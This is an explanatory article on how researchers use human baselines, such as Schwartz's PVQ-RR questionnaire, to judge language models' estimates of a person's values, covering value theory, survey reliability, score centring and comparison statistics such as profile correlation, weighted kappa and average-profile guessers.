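# Human baselines for judging how well AI infers people's values

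## What a human baseline measures

Value inference means estimating which values a person holds, and how strongly, from what the person says or does. Language models can do this from ordinary text such as chat histories, social media posts and messages to friends. To judge an estimate, researchers compare it with a human baseline, which is a measurement of values that comes from people, such as the same person's answers to a questionnaire.

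In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat with a chatbot named Day for about a month. One participant sent Day 184 messages over 40 days. She also answered a 57-item questionnaire about what matters to her, and a language model then used her chats to answer the same items for her. She rated herself 5 out of 6 ("like me") on caring for nature, while the model gave her 2 ("not like me"). When she saw the difference, she thought the model had a point. She said she cares a lot about nature but does little for the cause.

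The model's profile missed her questionnaire result by three points on a six-point scale, but it was much closer to her conduct as she describes it. Whether the model was right about her depends on what the profile should match and how much we should trust that standard.

### Values, beliefs and preferences

A value is a broad goal, such as security or benevolence, that guides a person's choices across situations. People rank these goals differently. Yun and colleagues separate values from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true, and from preferences, which concern what a person picks over something else. Someone who doesn't care much about nature can still believe that the climate is warming and prefer the train to the plane, perhaps just because the train is cheaper.

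Psychologists blur this distinction a little by calling values beliefs too. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, traces this usage to Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of acting or living is preferable to its opposite. Such a belief concerns what is desirable, so it can still be distinguished from a belief about how the world is. Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist whose theory most of this research relies on, kept Rokeach's idea and added that these beliefs are tied to feelings.

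Values also differ from attitudes and norms, which usually concern particular actions or objects. Schwartz (2022) writes that people rarely become aware of their values in everyday decisions, except when an action brings two values they cherish into conflict. This complicates measurement, because people answering a questionnaire have to report on something they seldom think about.

How important a value is to a person relative to her other values matters more than whether she holds it at all. Nearly everyone cares somewhat about security, for example. A value profile records this relative importance as one person's scores on all the values in a framework.

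### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's original 1992 theory has ten values. He derived them from three things that people everywhere have to cope with: their biological needs, the demands of coordinating with others, and the survival of groups. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same range into 19 narrower values.

| Original value | Goal | Values in the refined theory |
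| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought; self-direction–action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Power–dominance; power–resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
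| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Security–personal; security–societal |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking rules | Conformity–rules; conformity–interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Benevolence–caring; benevolence–dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Universalism–concern; universalism–nature; universalism–tolerance |

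The lists don't match perfectly. Face lies on the border between power and security, and humility was never part of the definition of tradition. It emerged because some of the old tradition items kept clustering apart from the others.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (these two share a wedge), benevolence, and universalism, which sits next to self-direction. One action can often serve two neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, Schwartz writes in *Basic Human Values* that seeking success for oneself (achievement) tends to strengthen one's social position (power) and to get in the way of helping people who need it (benevolence). Two axes summarise the circle. Openness to change is opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition),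 and self-enhancement (power, achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism).

Evidence for the ten-value circle comes from samples in 67 countries. Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values with 6,059 people in 10 countries. The values were statistically distinguishable, and their order around the circle was largely as predicted.

Opposed values conflict within a single act, but a person can pursue them at different times and in different places, for example by being ruthless at the office and devoted at home. A model that reads only that person's work messages will miss the values they pursue at home.

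### Where a baseline enters

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, use "value inference" for a larger process with three steps. Identification determines which values are relevant in a given context, estimation determines how each individual prioritises them, and aggregation combines the individual priorities into one set for the group. In their example of a public consultation on COVID-19 rules, the estimated priorities of a participant called Amber look very different from the group's. The list of values may omit something she cares about, which is a failure of identification, or the system may have misread what she did on the platform, which is a failure of estimation. She may also dispute that she differs from the group, in which case the aggregation needs rechecking.

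Studies that compare an AI's estimate with a human baseline deal almost entirely with estimation and take the list of values as given. If the framework lacks a value, the questionnaire and the model will both lack it, so they can agree closely while both leave out part of what a person values. Health may be one such value. In 45% of 255 samples, the health item of an earlier Schwartz survey fell far from the other security items. Schwartz and colleagues suspected that health is a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures, but it isn't among the framework's 19 values.

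The three steps also leave out the problem of value learning, which *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes as working out how far a given decision serves a given value. A model has to do this with each piece of evidence it uses. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the model gave one man a low score for the importance of being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He had given himself 5 out of 6, and found the reasoning "super forced".

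### Four kinds of baseline

Yun and colleagues present their study as one use of a general method, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Every use requires a human baseline, and they name three kinds.

The validated survey, meaning a questionnaire that earlier research has tested, was the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). Its 57 items measure the 19 values. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves.

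A behavioural baseline records what people do, such as how they allocate resources or when they ask for help. Yun and colleagues suggest it for robots. More generally, Liscio and colleagues favour observing behaviour because direct questions about values often draw incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't reflect real life. But behaviour is ambiguous too. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a known problem for algorithms that infer goals from behaviour is that many different sets of goals explain the same behaviour. A man who cycles to work may care about nature, his health or saving money. Liscio and colleagues would therefore also look at the reasons people give for their actions.

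The third kind is a domain value framework, a list of values for one field and a way to measure them. Yun and colleagues mention reproductive autonomy scales in healthcare and inventories of professional ethics.

Studies also use a fourth kind of baseline, human judgement of the material that the model reads. The judge can be the person whose values are being inferred. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a system that reads someone's exported chat histories and produces a separate value profile for each relationship. They asked 18 participants whether they showed more of a given value toward one contact than toward another, and compared the answers with the system's. They decided against outside readers, partly to protect private conversations and partly because strangers would lack the history needed to interpret them.

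That second worry has some support. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people rated the values expressed in social media posts. The average rank correlation between raters was 0.201, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly a rater held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post.

In AI evaluation, "human baseline" usually means the score that people get on a test that a model also takes, not a person's own value profile. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited. A model can beat that kind of baseline, but it can't beat a person's own value profile, because rating her higher on benevolence than she rates herself is just a discrepancy. A study can use both kinds of baseline by having outside readers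 and a model guess an author's values from the same posts, then comparing their guesses with the author's own answers. The readers' accuracy is then a human baseline in the usual sense.

### Three things a baseline can stand for

A baseline can represent a person's general priorities, enacted values or expressed values. General priorities are what matters to her across her life, which surveys like the PVQ-RR aim to measure. Enacted values show in her choices and conduct, and expressed values show in what she says or writes in a particular setting. Koo and colleagues profile a person's expressed values (which they call "demonstrated values") by relationship, and they treat no relationship's profile as more authentic than another's.

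An AI can be right about one of these and wrong about another. One man in their study got a low self-direction score for a particular friendship. He thought it fairly described how he behaves with that friend, with whom he takes the more supportive role, but the same score might be badly off as a measure of his general priorities. Similarly, the model's score of 2 for nature contradicts the priority the historian reported but roughly fits how she described her behavior.

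People can sincerely hold priorities that their conduct doesn't reflect. Schwartz notes that parents of dependent children have to limit risky pursuits however much they value stimulation, and that people with strongly ethnocentric peers find universalism hard to express.

All three run into trouble when a person hasn't mentioned a value. Another participant in the study by Yun and colleagues rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 on the grounds that he doesn't really think about it, but the subject had never come up in his chats. This is a mistake even as an estimate of expressed values, because saying nothing about a value differs from rejecting it. Koo and colleagues let their model answer "no data". When they left that option out in pilot tests, models gave artificially low ratings to values that people had not discussed.

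Researchers disagree about how much a person's value priorities depend on context. Schwartz holds that values apply across situations, though they influence action only when they are relevant. Liscio and colleagues give context more weight, noting that someone who usually ranks freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. The more often such reversals happen, the less a single survey profile helps predict what the person will want in a particular case, even if an AI reproduces the profile accurately.

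### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are, across its items or when it is repeated. Validity is how well it measures what its makers intend. A questionnaire could give someone the same score every week but mostly measure their wish to look good, which would make it reliable but not valid.

Reliability can fail even in an established survey. The PVQ-RR has three items for each value, and someone who cares about the value should tend to endorse all three. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this consistency, approaches 1 when answers to the items are strongly correlated. Among the 20 people in the study by Yun and colleagues, it was 0.88 for stimulation and only 0.18 for self-direction–thought. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but an AI can hardly match a person's score closely when the answers behind it are barely correlated.

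Raising a survey's reliability can reduce its validity. Schwartz and colleagues explain that the older surveys used varied items to cover the whole of each broad value, which lowered the consistency between items. Near-identical questions would have scored higher on consistency but covered less of each value. They responded by defining more, narrower values.

Validity also fails for more ordinary reasons. In the interviews by Yun and colleagues, one woman realised she had misread several items. Another had trouble with the words "secure and stable" because agreeing might make her sound like a Republican. A third thought Korean respondents like her tend to choose the middle of any scale. In each case, an accurate estimate of the person's values could have scored lower because it didn't reproduce a flaw in the baseline.

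Researchers can test validity indirectly by checking whether scores behave as the theory predicts. Koo and colleagues checked theirs against the circle of values in Schwartz's theory. Across conversations, ratings of neighbouring values correlated at 0.26 on average and ratings of opposing values at −0.17, as expected. Their prompt weakens this evidence because it told the model to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, and a model that knows the theory might reproduce the circle regardless of whose conversation it was rating.

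When an AI's estimate differs from a human baseline, either one may be wrong, or the two may measure different things. Agreement is ambiguous too, because a person who wants to seem generous can seem so both in her chats and on the questionnaire. Asking people afterwards which answer is right doesn't fully resolve this, because the AI's explanation can sway them. One man, whom the model scored lower on national security than he had scored himself, began to agree with the model after reading its explanation. Koo and colleagues had participants record their judgements before seeing any of the system's output, so the output could not influence those judgements.

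## Validated surveys as the baseline

A questionnaire turns a person's values into numbers that a model can try to match. Yun and colleagues chose the PVQ-RR partly because Schwartz presents the values it measures as universal and because they expect these values to stay fairly stable through life. Values that shifted from month to month would make a poor benchmark.

### From 57 answers to 19 scores

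Each item of the PVQ-RR is one sentence about what a person finds important. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives the example "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which measures conformity. Respondents get a version that matches their gender and rate how similar the person is to them: not like me at all (1), not like me (2), a little like me (3), moderately like me (4), like me (5) or very much like me (6). Ninety per cent of respondents take four to eight minutes to complete the 57 items.

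Four of the scale's six labels express some similarity because people tend to find most values desirable, so the scale needs finer distinctions at that end. The questionnaire never uses the word "values". Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, explain that people may never have put their values into words, but they naturally compare themselves with others. Respondents judge how similar the described person is to them, rather than how similar they are to her. They know only one thing about her, which is something she cares about, so they judge that. If they started from themselves, they might think of something unrelated to values.

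To score a value, the researcher averages its three items and subtracts the person's mean over all 57 items, a step called within-person centring. Suppose a woman rates the three items on nature 5, 6 and 5, which average 5.33. If her overall mean is 4.20, her centred score for universalism–nature is 5.33 − 4.20 = +1.13, so nature matters clearly more to her than her average value does.

How much a centred score of +1.13 tells us about a person depends on the value. Schwartz and Cieciuch computed the mean centred score for each value in 49 cultural groups. The median of these means was −0.11 for universalism–nature, so +1.13 is fairly distinctive there. It was 0.79 for benevolence–caring, where +1.13 would be ordinary. Power–dominance had the lowest median, −1.40. A model with no information about a person could get much of their profile roughly right by predicting the usual answers.

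### What centring removes and what it costs

Some people call almost everything "like me", and others give lower ratings overall. Another woman could give nature the same 5, 6 and 5 but average 5.5 over the whole questionnaire. Her centred score would be −0.17, which makes nature a slightly below-average priority for her. Schwartz prefers such relative scores for most purposes because he thinks people act on trade-offs between values.

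The drawback of centring is that a person's scores must add up to zero. If her raw score for one value rises by a point and her other answers stay the same, her overall mean rises by 1/19 of a point, or about 0.05. Her centred score for that value then rises by 0.95, and the other 18 each drop by 0.05, although she cares about them as much as before. For the same reason, nobody can have high centred scores on all 19 values.

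Some people who give higher ratings across all values may really care more about everything. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) found that, among 54,673 respondents from 29 countries, those with higher mean ratings reported more sense of direction in life (r = 0.22) and felt more positive about themselves (r = 0.24). They suggest that the mean partly reflects how far values guide a person at all. A habit of agreeing could produce some of this, because the item on feeling positive asked people whether they agreed with a statement. It would explain less of the mean's correlation with health (r = 0.14), because people rated their health from very bad to very good.

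Centring also changes what a correlation means. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi discuss, valuing power correlated with agreeableness, a personality trait, at −0.25 in raw ratings and −0.57 in centred ones. The centred correlation is based on how highly people rate power relative to their other values, regardless of the raw rating.

GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centred scores for comparing priorities and raw scores for checking whether items belong together. The choice doesn't affect the correlation between one person's profile and an AI's estimate of it, because centring subtracts the same number from all of that person's scores, which doesn't change their order or spacing. The choice does matter when a study measures gaps in points or compares many people on one value. For example, if a model rated everyone half a point too low on every value, the bias would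 appear in raw scores but not in centred ones.

### What "validated" means

The broadest evidence on the PVQ-RR comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch, who assembled answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. Cronbach's alpha averaged 0.70 over the 19 values. For 15 of them, it exceeded 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch adopted this lenient threshold because each value has only three items. Of the other four values, self-direction–thought passed it in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in 4. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, also found humility the least consistent of the 19. Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that humility is inherently less consistent because it combines self-restraint with putting others first.

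Alpha averaged 0.65 for self-direction–thought, so the 0.18 that Yun and colleagues got from 20 people is probably due more to their small sample than to the questionnaire. Broader scores are more consistent, with alpha averaging 0.76 for the ten original values and 0.84 for the four groups at the ends of the two axes. A small AI study could test these scores with more confidence, but in less detail.

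A score averaged from only three items is coarse. Someone who overlooks the word "never" and answers 2 instead of 5 shifts their average by a full point. Scores are imprecise even when people answer carefully. Suppose people's scores on a value have a standard deviation of 0.9, which is typical of the 532 respondents in Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*. With an alpha of 0.70, the standard error of one person's score is about half a point, so a score of 4.5 is compatible with a true score anywhere from roughly 3.5 to 5.5. Six items of the same quality would raise alpha to about 0.82 and cut the standard error to about 0.35.

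Three items are also too few to test whether they all measure one thing. They yield six variances and covariances, and the usual one-factor model estimates six quantities from them. The model therefore fits perfectly whatever people answer, as *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* acknowledges, so researchers have to test several values together. When Schwartz and Cieciuch did so, the self-transcendence values separated well in nearly every group. The model for achievement and the two power values met one of three standards of fit in only 22 groups, and it tended to fit worse in less developed countries. It would be unfair to blame an AI model for confusing power with achievement where respondents hardly distinguish them.

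Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether a person would answer the same way next month. Schwartz and Cieciuch report no figure for stability over time. This matters for AI studies because the model may read messages from several weeks, while the questionnaire records answers from one afternoon. Researchers could give the questionnaire before and after the messages and compare each person's two sets of answers. If the two sets don't match closely, even a perfect estimate of someone's underlying priorities would miss some of their answers on either day.

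Researchers can check a survey's validity against the circle of values. They use multidimensional scaling to draw a map that places two values close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. On Schwartz and Cieciuch's map for all 49 groups combined, the 19 values appeared in exactly the order the theory predicts. Every group matched this map closely on the dimension from personal to social values. Forty groups also matched it closely on the dimension from growth to self-protection, but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. Borg and Bardi found that centring the ratings makes the circle rounder, although the circle appears in raw ratings too. The match between the maps and the theory is good evidence that the items measure roughly what the theory describes, but it concerns patterns over many people, and one individual's scores can still be wrong.

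Comparing scores across cultures is harder. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the survey items relate to the same values in each culture, and about equally strongly, apart from some problems with power and achievement. They conclude that researchers can compare the order of values in different cultures, and how values correlate with other things. Comparing average scores also requires scalar invariance, which means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same ratings wherever they live. No set of values passed that test, so a Korean and a Brazilian who care equally about tradition may rate it differently. The 20 participants in the study by Yun and colleagues came from diverse cultural backgrounds, so differences in their scores on a single value partly reflect how they use the scale.

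Surveys can work better or worse within one country than the international average. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured all 19 values consistently in 9,590 people. Yang and colleagues dropped seven of the 57 items in an earlier version of the survey to get a measurement model that fit the data.

### Shorter and different surveys

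| Survey | Length | What it measures | Mean alpha, ten values | Suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PVQ-RR | 57 items, 4–8 minutes | 19 narrow or ten broad values | 0.76 | Detailed profiles of individuals |
| PVQ-40 | 40 items, 4–8 minutes | Ten values | 0.64 | Comparison with older data |
| PVQ-21 | 21 items, 2–5 minutes | Ten values, some hard to separate | 0.57 | Large surveys with little room |
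| World Values Survey | Around 300 questions | Attitudes to religion, politics, family and more | – | Comparing societies over time |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 30 items | Five moral concerns | – | Moral and political judgement |

The PVQ-40 saves no time because its items have two sentences each. The PVQ-21 does save time, and it is part of the European Social Survey, which covers much of Europe every two years. It has two items for each value, except universalism, which has three. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) report in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that earlier studies could tell only seven of its ten values apart. In the German data that GESIS analysed, the estimated correlation between achievement and power was 0.98. Schwartz, who used multidimensional scaling, counts all ten values as distinct in 79% of samples,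 but those samples were large and came from relatively developed countries, both of which make the values easier to tell apart. A study that uses the PVQ-21 as its baseline can hardly test whether an AI distinguishes ambition from a wish for control.

The PVQ-21 also has its codes the other way round, with 1 for "very much like me". If a researcher forgets to reverse them, good estimates will correlate negatively with the survey. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* covers two even shorter questionnaires, one with 20 items and one with ten. The ten-item version has only one item per value, so researchers can't check its internal consistency.

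The World Values Survey is useful for checking whether a model accurately describes what people in a given country tend to think, but it doesn't show how one person ranks her values against each other. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when judging right and wrong. This makes it suitable for an AI that reads political arguments, but it has no scale for pleasure, novelty or achievement, which may be most of what a person chats about. Cross-cultural researchers also use it less than Schwartz's measures. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review, counted 10 articles on moral foundations and 34 on Schwartz's values.

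### Where self-report goes wrong

People may answer survey questions in ways that make them look good. Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026), in *On being better than average in values*, think self-reports of values are probably genuine, since earlier research found little sign of people managing their image. But someone who expects to discuss her answers with a researcher, as in the interviews by Yun and colleagues, has more reason to polish them than an anonymous panel member.

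Answers that reflect aspiration are harder to class as errors. The items are about what is important to a person, so a woman who wishes she did more for nature can truthfully say that caring for nature is like her.

Misreading adds noise, as participants in the VAPT study discovered. Items with two sentences are also a problem because a respondent may agree with only one of them. For example, one PVQ-21 item combines being creative with doing things in one's own original way, but someone can like new ideas and still prefer to do things the usual way. The PVQ-RR makes this less likely by using single-sentence items.

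Response styles vary between people and between cultures. Centring corrects for a habit of rating everything high or low, but not for a habit of staying near the middle of the scale. A person with strong priorities who only answers 3 or 4 will have a flat profile even after centring, so if a model describes those priorities correctly, its description will seem exaggerated.

Limited self-knowledge is a problem for any questionnaire. Schwartz's first survey had people rate abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", which assumes they have direct access to their values. Rating how similar they are to the people described in his later portraits takes less self-knowledge, but people who are wrong about what they care about will also misjudge that similarity.

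### Seeing oneself as better than average

Elster and colleagues measured a distortion that could affect self-reports. They had 993 people in the US, China and Malaysia fill in a 57-item PVQ twice, once about themselves and once about most other people, and analysed the ten broad values. The Americans rated benevolence at 5.06 for themselves and 4.54 for others, and power at 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for others.

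For each value, Elster and colleagues also sorted people into thirds by how important it was to them. With ten values and three countries, there were 30 comparisons for each third. In the top third, people rated the value higher for themselves than for others in 27 of the 30 comparisons. The average gap was about half a standard deviation in the US and China and a third of a standard deviation in Malaysia. In the bottom third, people rated the value higher for others in 23 of the 30 comparisons.

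We should expect some of this without any bias, because a person who cares about tradition more than most people is right to rate others lower. The results for power are harder to explain that way. Among people in the top third for power, Americans and Chinese thought that others cared about it as much as they did, and Malaysians thought that others cared more. People also tended to rate themselves higher relative to others on values their society prized more, with correlations of 0.56 in the US, 0.41 in China and 0.38 in Malaysia.

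The effect appeared again in two further studies. People in the original study might have answered the second questionnaire with the first in mind, so Elster and colleagues had another 363 Americans rate others ten weeks after rating themselves. The gap in the top third was 0.91 standard deviations, larger than before. In the other study, 227 Israeli students used Schwartz's older survey and saw a bigger difference between themselves and students across the university than between themselves and students in their own department.

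This evidence doesn't establish that people overstate their own benevolence, because the gap could come entirely from a low opinion of strangers. Elster and colleagues note that people often misjudge the values of distant groups. The effect therefore gives no basis for adjusting anyone's PVQ-RR scores, but it does give reason for caution about surveys that ask people to compare themselves with others.

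### Putting an AI's estimate on the survey's scale

A researcher can have the model answer all 57 items as the person would, as Yun and colleagues did, or give the model definitions of the 19 values and have it score each one directly.

The researcher averages and centres the model's item-by-item answers in the same way as the person's own, so she can compare the two profiles in points. She can also trace a disagreement to a particular item and find out whether the person misread it. She can compute alpha for the model's answers too, but a high figure means little, because a model that bases three answers on a single impression of someone's attitude to nature will be very consistent. Repeated runs give a better measure of how much the answers vary by chance. For *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), a study of values in the models' own answers, researchers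 gave the PVQ-RR to each of four models ten times and averaged the results.

The drawback is that the model has to answer all 57 items, usually without evidence for some of them, because few people tell a chatbot how they feel about that many things.

Direct scoring requires fewer judgements. The model can cite passages for each value, and it can decline to score one, as Koo and colleagues allowed with a "no data" option. But its scores aren't calibrated to the PVQ-RR, so a 5 out of 6 for benevolence may not correspond to three answers of "like me". Researchers can compare how the model and the survey rank the values, but comparing the scores themselves makes sense only after they have calibrated the model on people whose survey scores they know.

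If the model leaves some values out, its scores and the person's survey scores both have to be centred using only the values the model scored. For example, a model might score 12 of the 19 values and reproduce a woman's survey scores for those 12 exactly. Those scores average 4.8, while her mean over all 19 is 4.2. If the researcher centres the model's scores on 4.8 and hers on 4.2, the model will appear to be 0.6 points too low on all 12 values.

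## Statistics for comparing an AI's estimate with a baseline

An AI can rank a person's values correctly but get every score wrong, or come close on every score without distinguishing that person from anyone else. No single statistic covers both cases, so researchers have to decide what they want to know before they choose one.

| Question | Statistic | What it doesn't depend on |
| --- | --- | --- |
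| Are one person's values in the right order? | Profile correlation | Whether the scores are all too high or too spread out |
| Are people in the right order on one value? | Across-person correlation | A bias that is the same for everyone |
| Are the scores the same? | Exact agreement, agreement within one point, mean absolute error, quadratic weighted kappa | The order as such |
| Do answers to related items fit together? | Cronbach's alpha | Whether the answers are right |
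| Do the estimates vary as much as people do? | Ratio of standard deviations, earth mover's distance | Who gave which answer |

### Order within a person and among people

A profile correlation compares the AI's profile of a person with the person's own, value by value. Pearson's version is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x and y are the AI's score and the person's score for a value, and x̄ and ȳ are the means of the two profiles. The result is 1 if the profiles rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one is the other turned upside down.

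Spearman's version uses only the order. The researcher ranks the values in each profile, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each value, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

for n values. This fits the question of which values come first. But swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ by the same amount whether they differ by 0.03 points or by a whole point, and the standard error of a PVQ-RR score is about half a point. Much of the order in the middle of a profile is therefore chance. Ties are also unavoidable, because an average of three answers from 1 to 6 can take only 16 different values and the profile has 19. With ties, researchers should compute Pearson's r on the ranks, as the short formula is no longer exact.

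The across-person correlation uses the same formulas with people in place of values. For benevolence, x is the AI's score for each person and y is that person's own score. A high correlation means the AI tends to give higher scores to people in the sample who care more about benevolence.

The two correlations can differ widely in the same data. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and had a language model answer surveys and play economic games as each of them would. They first used GPT-4o and later reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. With the interviews as evidence, the newer model's profile correlation over the Big Five personality traits was 0.83, while its across-person correlation averaged 0.56. Over the five games, the figures were 0.48 and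 0.11. Park and colleagues explain that a model can get much of the games profile right just by giving higher estimates for the games that draw larger amounts from everyone.

### The same score

Neither correlation shows whether a 5 should have been a 4. Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the AI and the person give the same number, and agreement within one point also counts near misses. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, in points. Quadratic weighted kappa compares the disagreement between the AI and the person with the disagreement to expect by chance:

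κ = 1 − Σw·O / Σw·E, with w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here i is the AI's answer, j is the person's and k is the number of options. O is the observed share of each combination of answers, and E is the share expected if the AI's answers were shuffled at random. On a six-point scale, a one-point gap has a weight of 0.04, a three-point gap 0.36 and a five-point gap 1. The three-point gap on nature in the study by Yun and colleagues would count as much as nine one-point gaps.

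Suppose a person answers six items with 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1. One model answers 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and another answers 4 every time.

| | Exact agreement | Within one point | Mean absolute error | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 33% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Always 4 | 17% | 67% | 1.33 | 0 |

The first model looks poor on exact agreement and excellent on kappa, so reporting only one of these figures can mislead readers. The second model uses no information about the person, yet two-thirds of its answers are within one point. Agreement within one point is very easy to get on a scale where most people answer 4 or 5.

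With quadratic weights, kappa equals twice the covariance of the two sets of answers, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. Statisticians call this the concordance correlation coefficient for continuous scores. It equals Pearson's r if the two sets have the same mean and spread, and otherwise it is closer to zero.

Averages can also hide how far off a single score may be. Bland–Altman limits give the range that should contain about 95% of the differences between two sets of scores. They are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* compared one half of the models' PVQ-RR runs with the other and found a mean difference of only 0.08 points, but limits of about −0.8 to +1.0.

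When error and correlation disagree, it helps to split the error into level (the mean of a profile), spread (how far apart its scores are) and pattern (which traits or values are high). Park and colleagues did this for the Big Five. Simulations from interviews and from survey answers captured the pattern about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.82. But the mean absolute error was 0.57 for interviews and 0.49 for surveys, because the interview simulations misjudged people's overall level more and exaggerated the spread. With centred value scores, every profile has a mean of zero, so only errors of spread and pattern remain.

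### Consistency across items

Cronbach's alpha for k items is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₜ²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of one item across people and σₜ² is the variance of their total scores. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, totals vary much more than single items do. Three items with a variance of 1 that correlate at 0.44 give totals with a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.44 = 5.64, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/5.64) = 0.70.

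When alpha is computed for an AI's answers, the formula doesn't use the answers people gave themselves. Assigning each set of AI answers to the wrong person would leave alpha unchanged, so an estimate can be consistent and still wrong. In the study by Park and colleagues, alpha for the Big Five was 0.84 for the participants and between 0.90 and 0.92 for the simulations that drew on interviews or surveys. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to less random noise in the simulations' answers, which doesn't show that those answers were accurate.

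### Why guessing the average works so well

Because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, an AI that gives everyone the average profile will correlate well with nearly everyone. Here are invented centred scores for five values:

| Value | Population average | Person | AI estimate | Person minus average | AI minus average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
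| Self-direction | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Security | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Tradition | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Power | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The population average correlates at 0.92 with this person's value profile, and the AI's estimate correlates at 0.97. This small difference understates what the AI adds, because its estimate reflects that she cares less about security and more about tradition than most people do, which the average can't. If we subtract the population average from both her profile and the AI's estimate, the two still correlate at 0.94. Subtracting it from the baseline guess leaves a row of zeros, for which the correlation is undefined. The AI's departures from the average are about 1.5 times as spread out as hers, an error that the correlation of 0.94 doesn't reflect.

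Without the average-profile guesser's 0.92 for comparison, a reader would take a profile correlation of 0.9 as proof that an AI understands people. Every study of value inference should therefore score an average-profile guesser on the same people and with the same statistics as the AI.

The guesser should be as accurate as possible. Researchers should leave the target person out when they compute the average, and they should match the guess to the statistic: the most common answer is best for exact agreement, the median for absolute error and the mean for squared error. In a study of 20 people, the sample's own average is unreliable, so published norms such as those from the 49 cultural groups may work better, though they are slightly less accurate if they come from a different population or year. On the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes, Park and colleagues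 matched 59.3% of answers by always giving their own sample's most common answer. The most common answers from the public 2022 survey matched 56.3%, on a slightly smaller set of questions.

Studies often leave out a comparison with the average answer, and including it can reverse a conclusion. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models that stand in for survey respondents. Six compared the model's answers with each participant's own over several questions, but none of those six reported how well the average answer would have done. Ahn and colleagues then ran the comparison on four public datasets, and in all four the average answer of the other participants beat the language model by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

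Ahn and colleagues also subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the human and the model's answers, then squared the correlation between the remainders. The model's answers explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in how people differed from the average. These shares are small, but they are not due to chance. In one dataset the share was 4.4%, and it never exceeded 0.04% when the researchers swapped the model's predictions between participants 10,000 times. This swap is an easy test for any value study, because an AI that has learned something about individuals must do worse when its predictions are matched to the wrong people.

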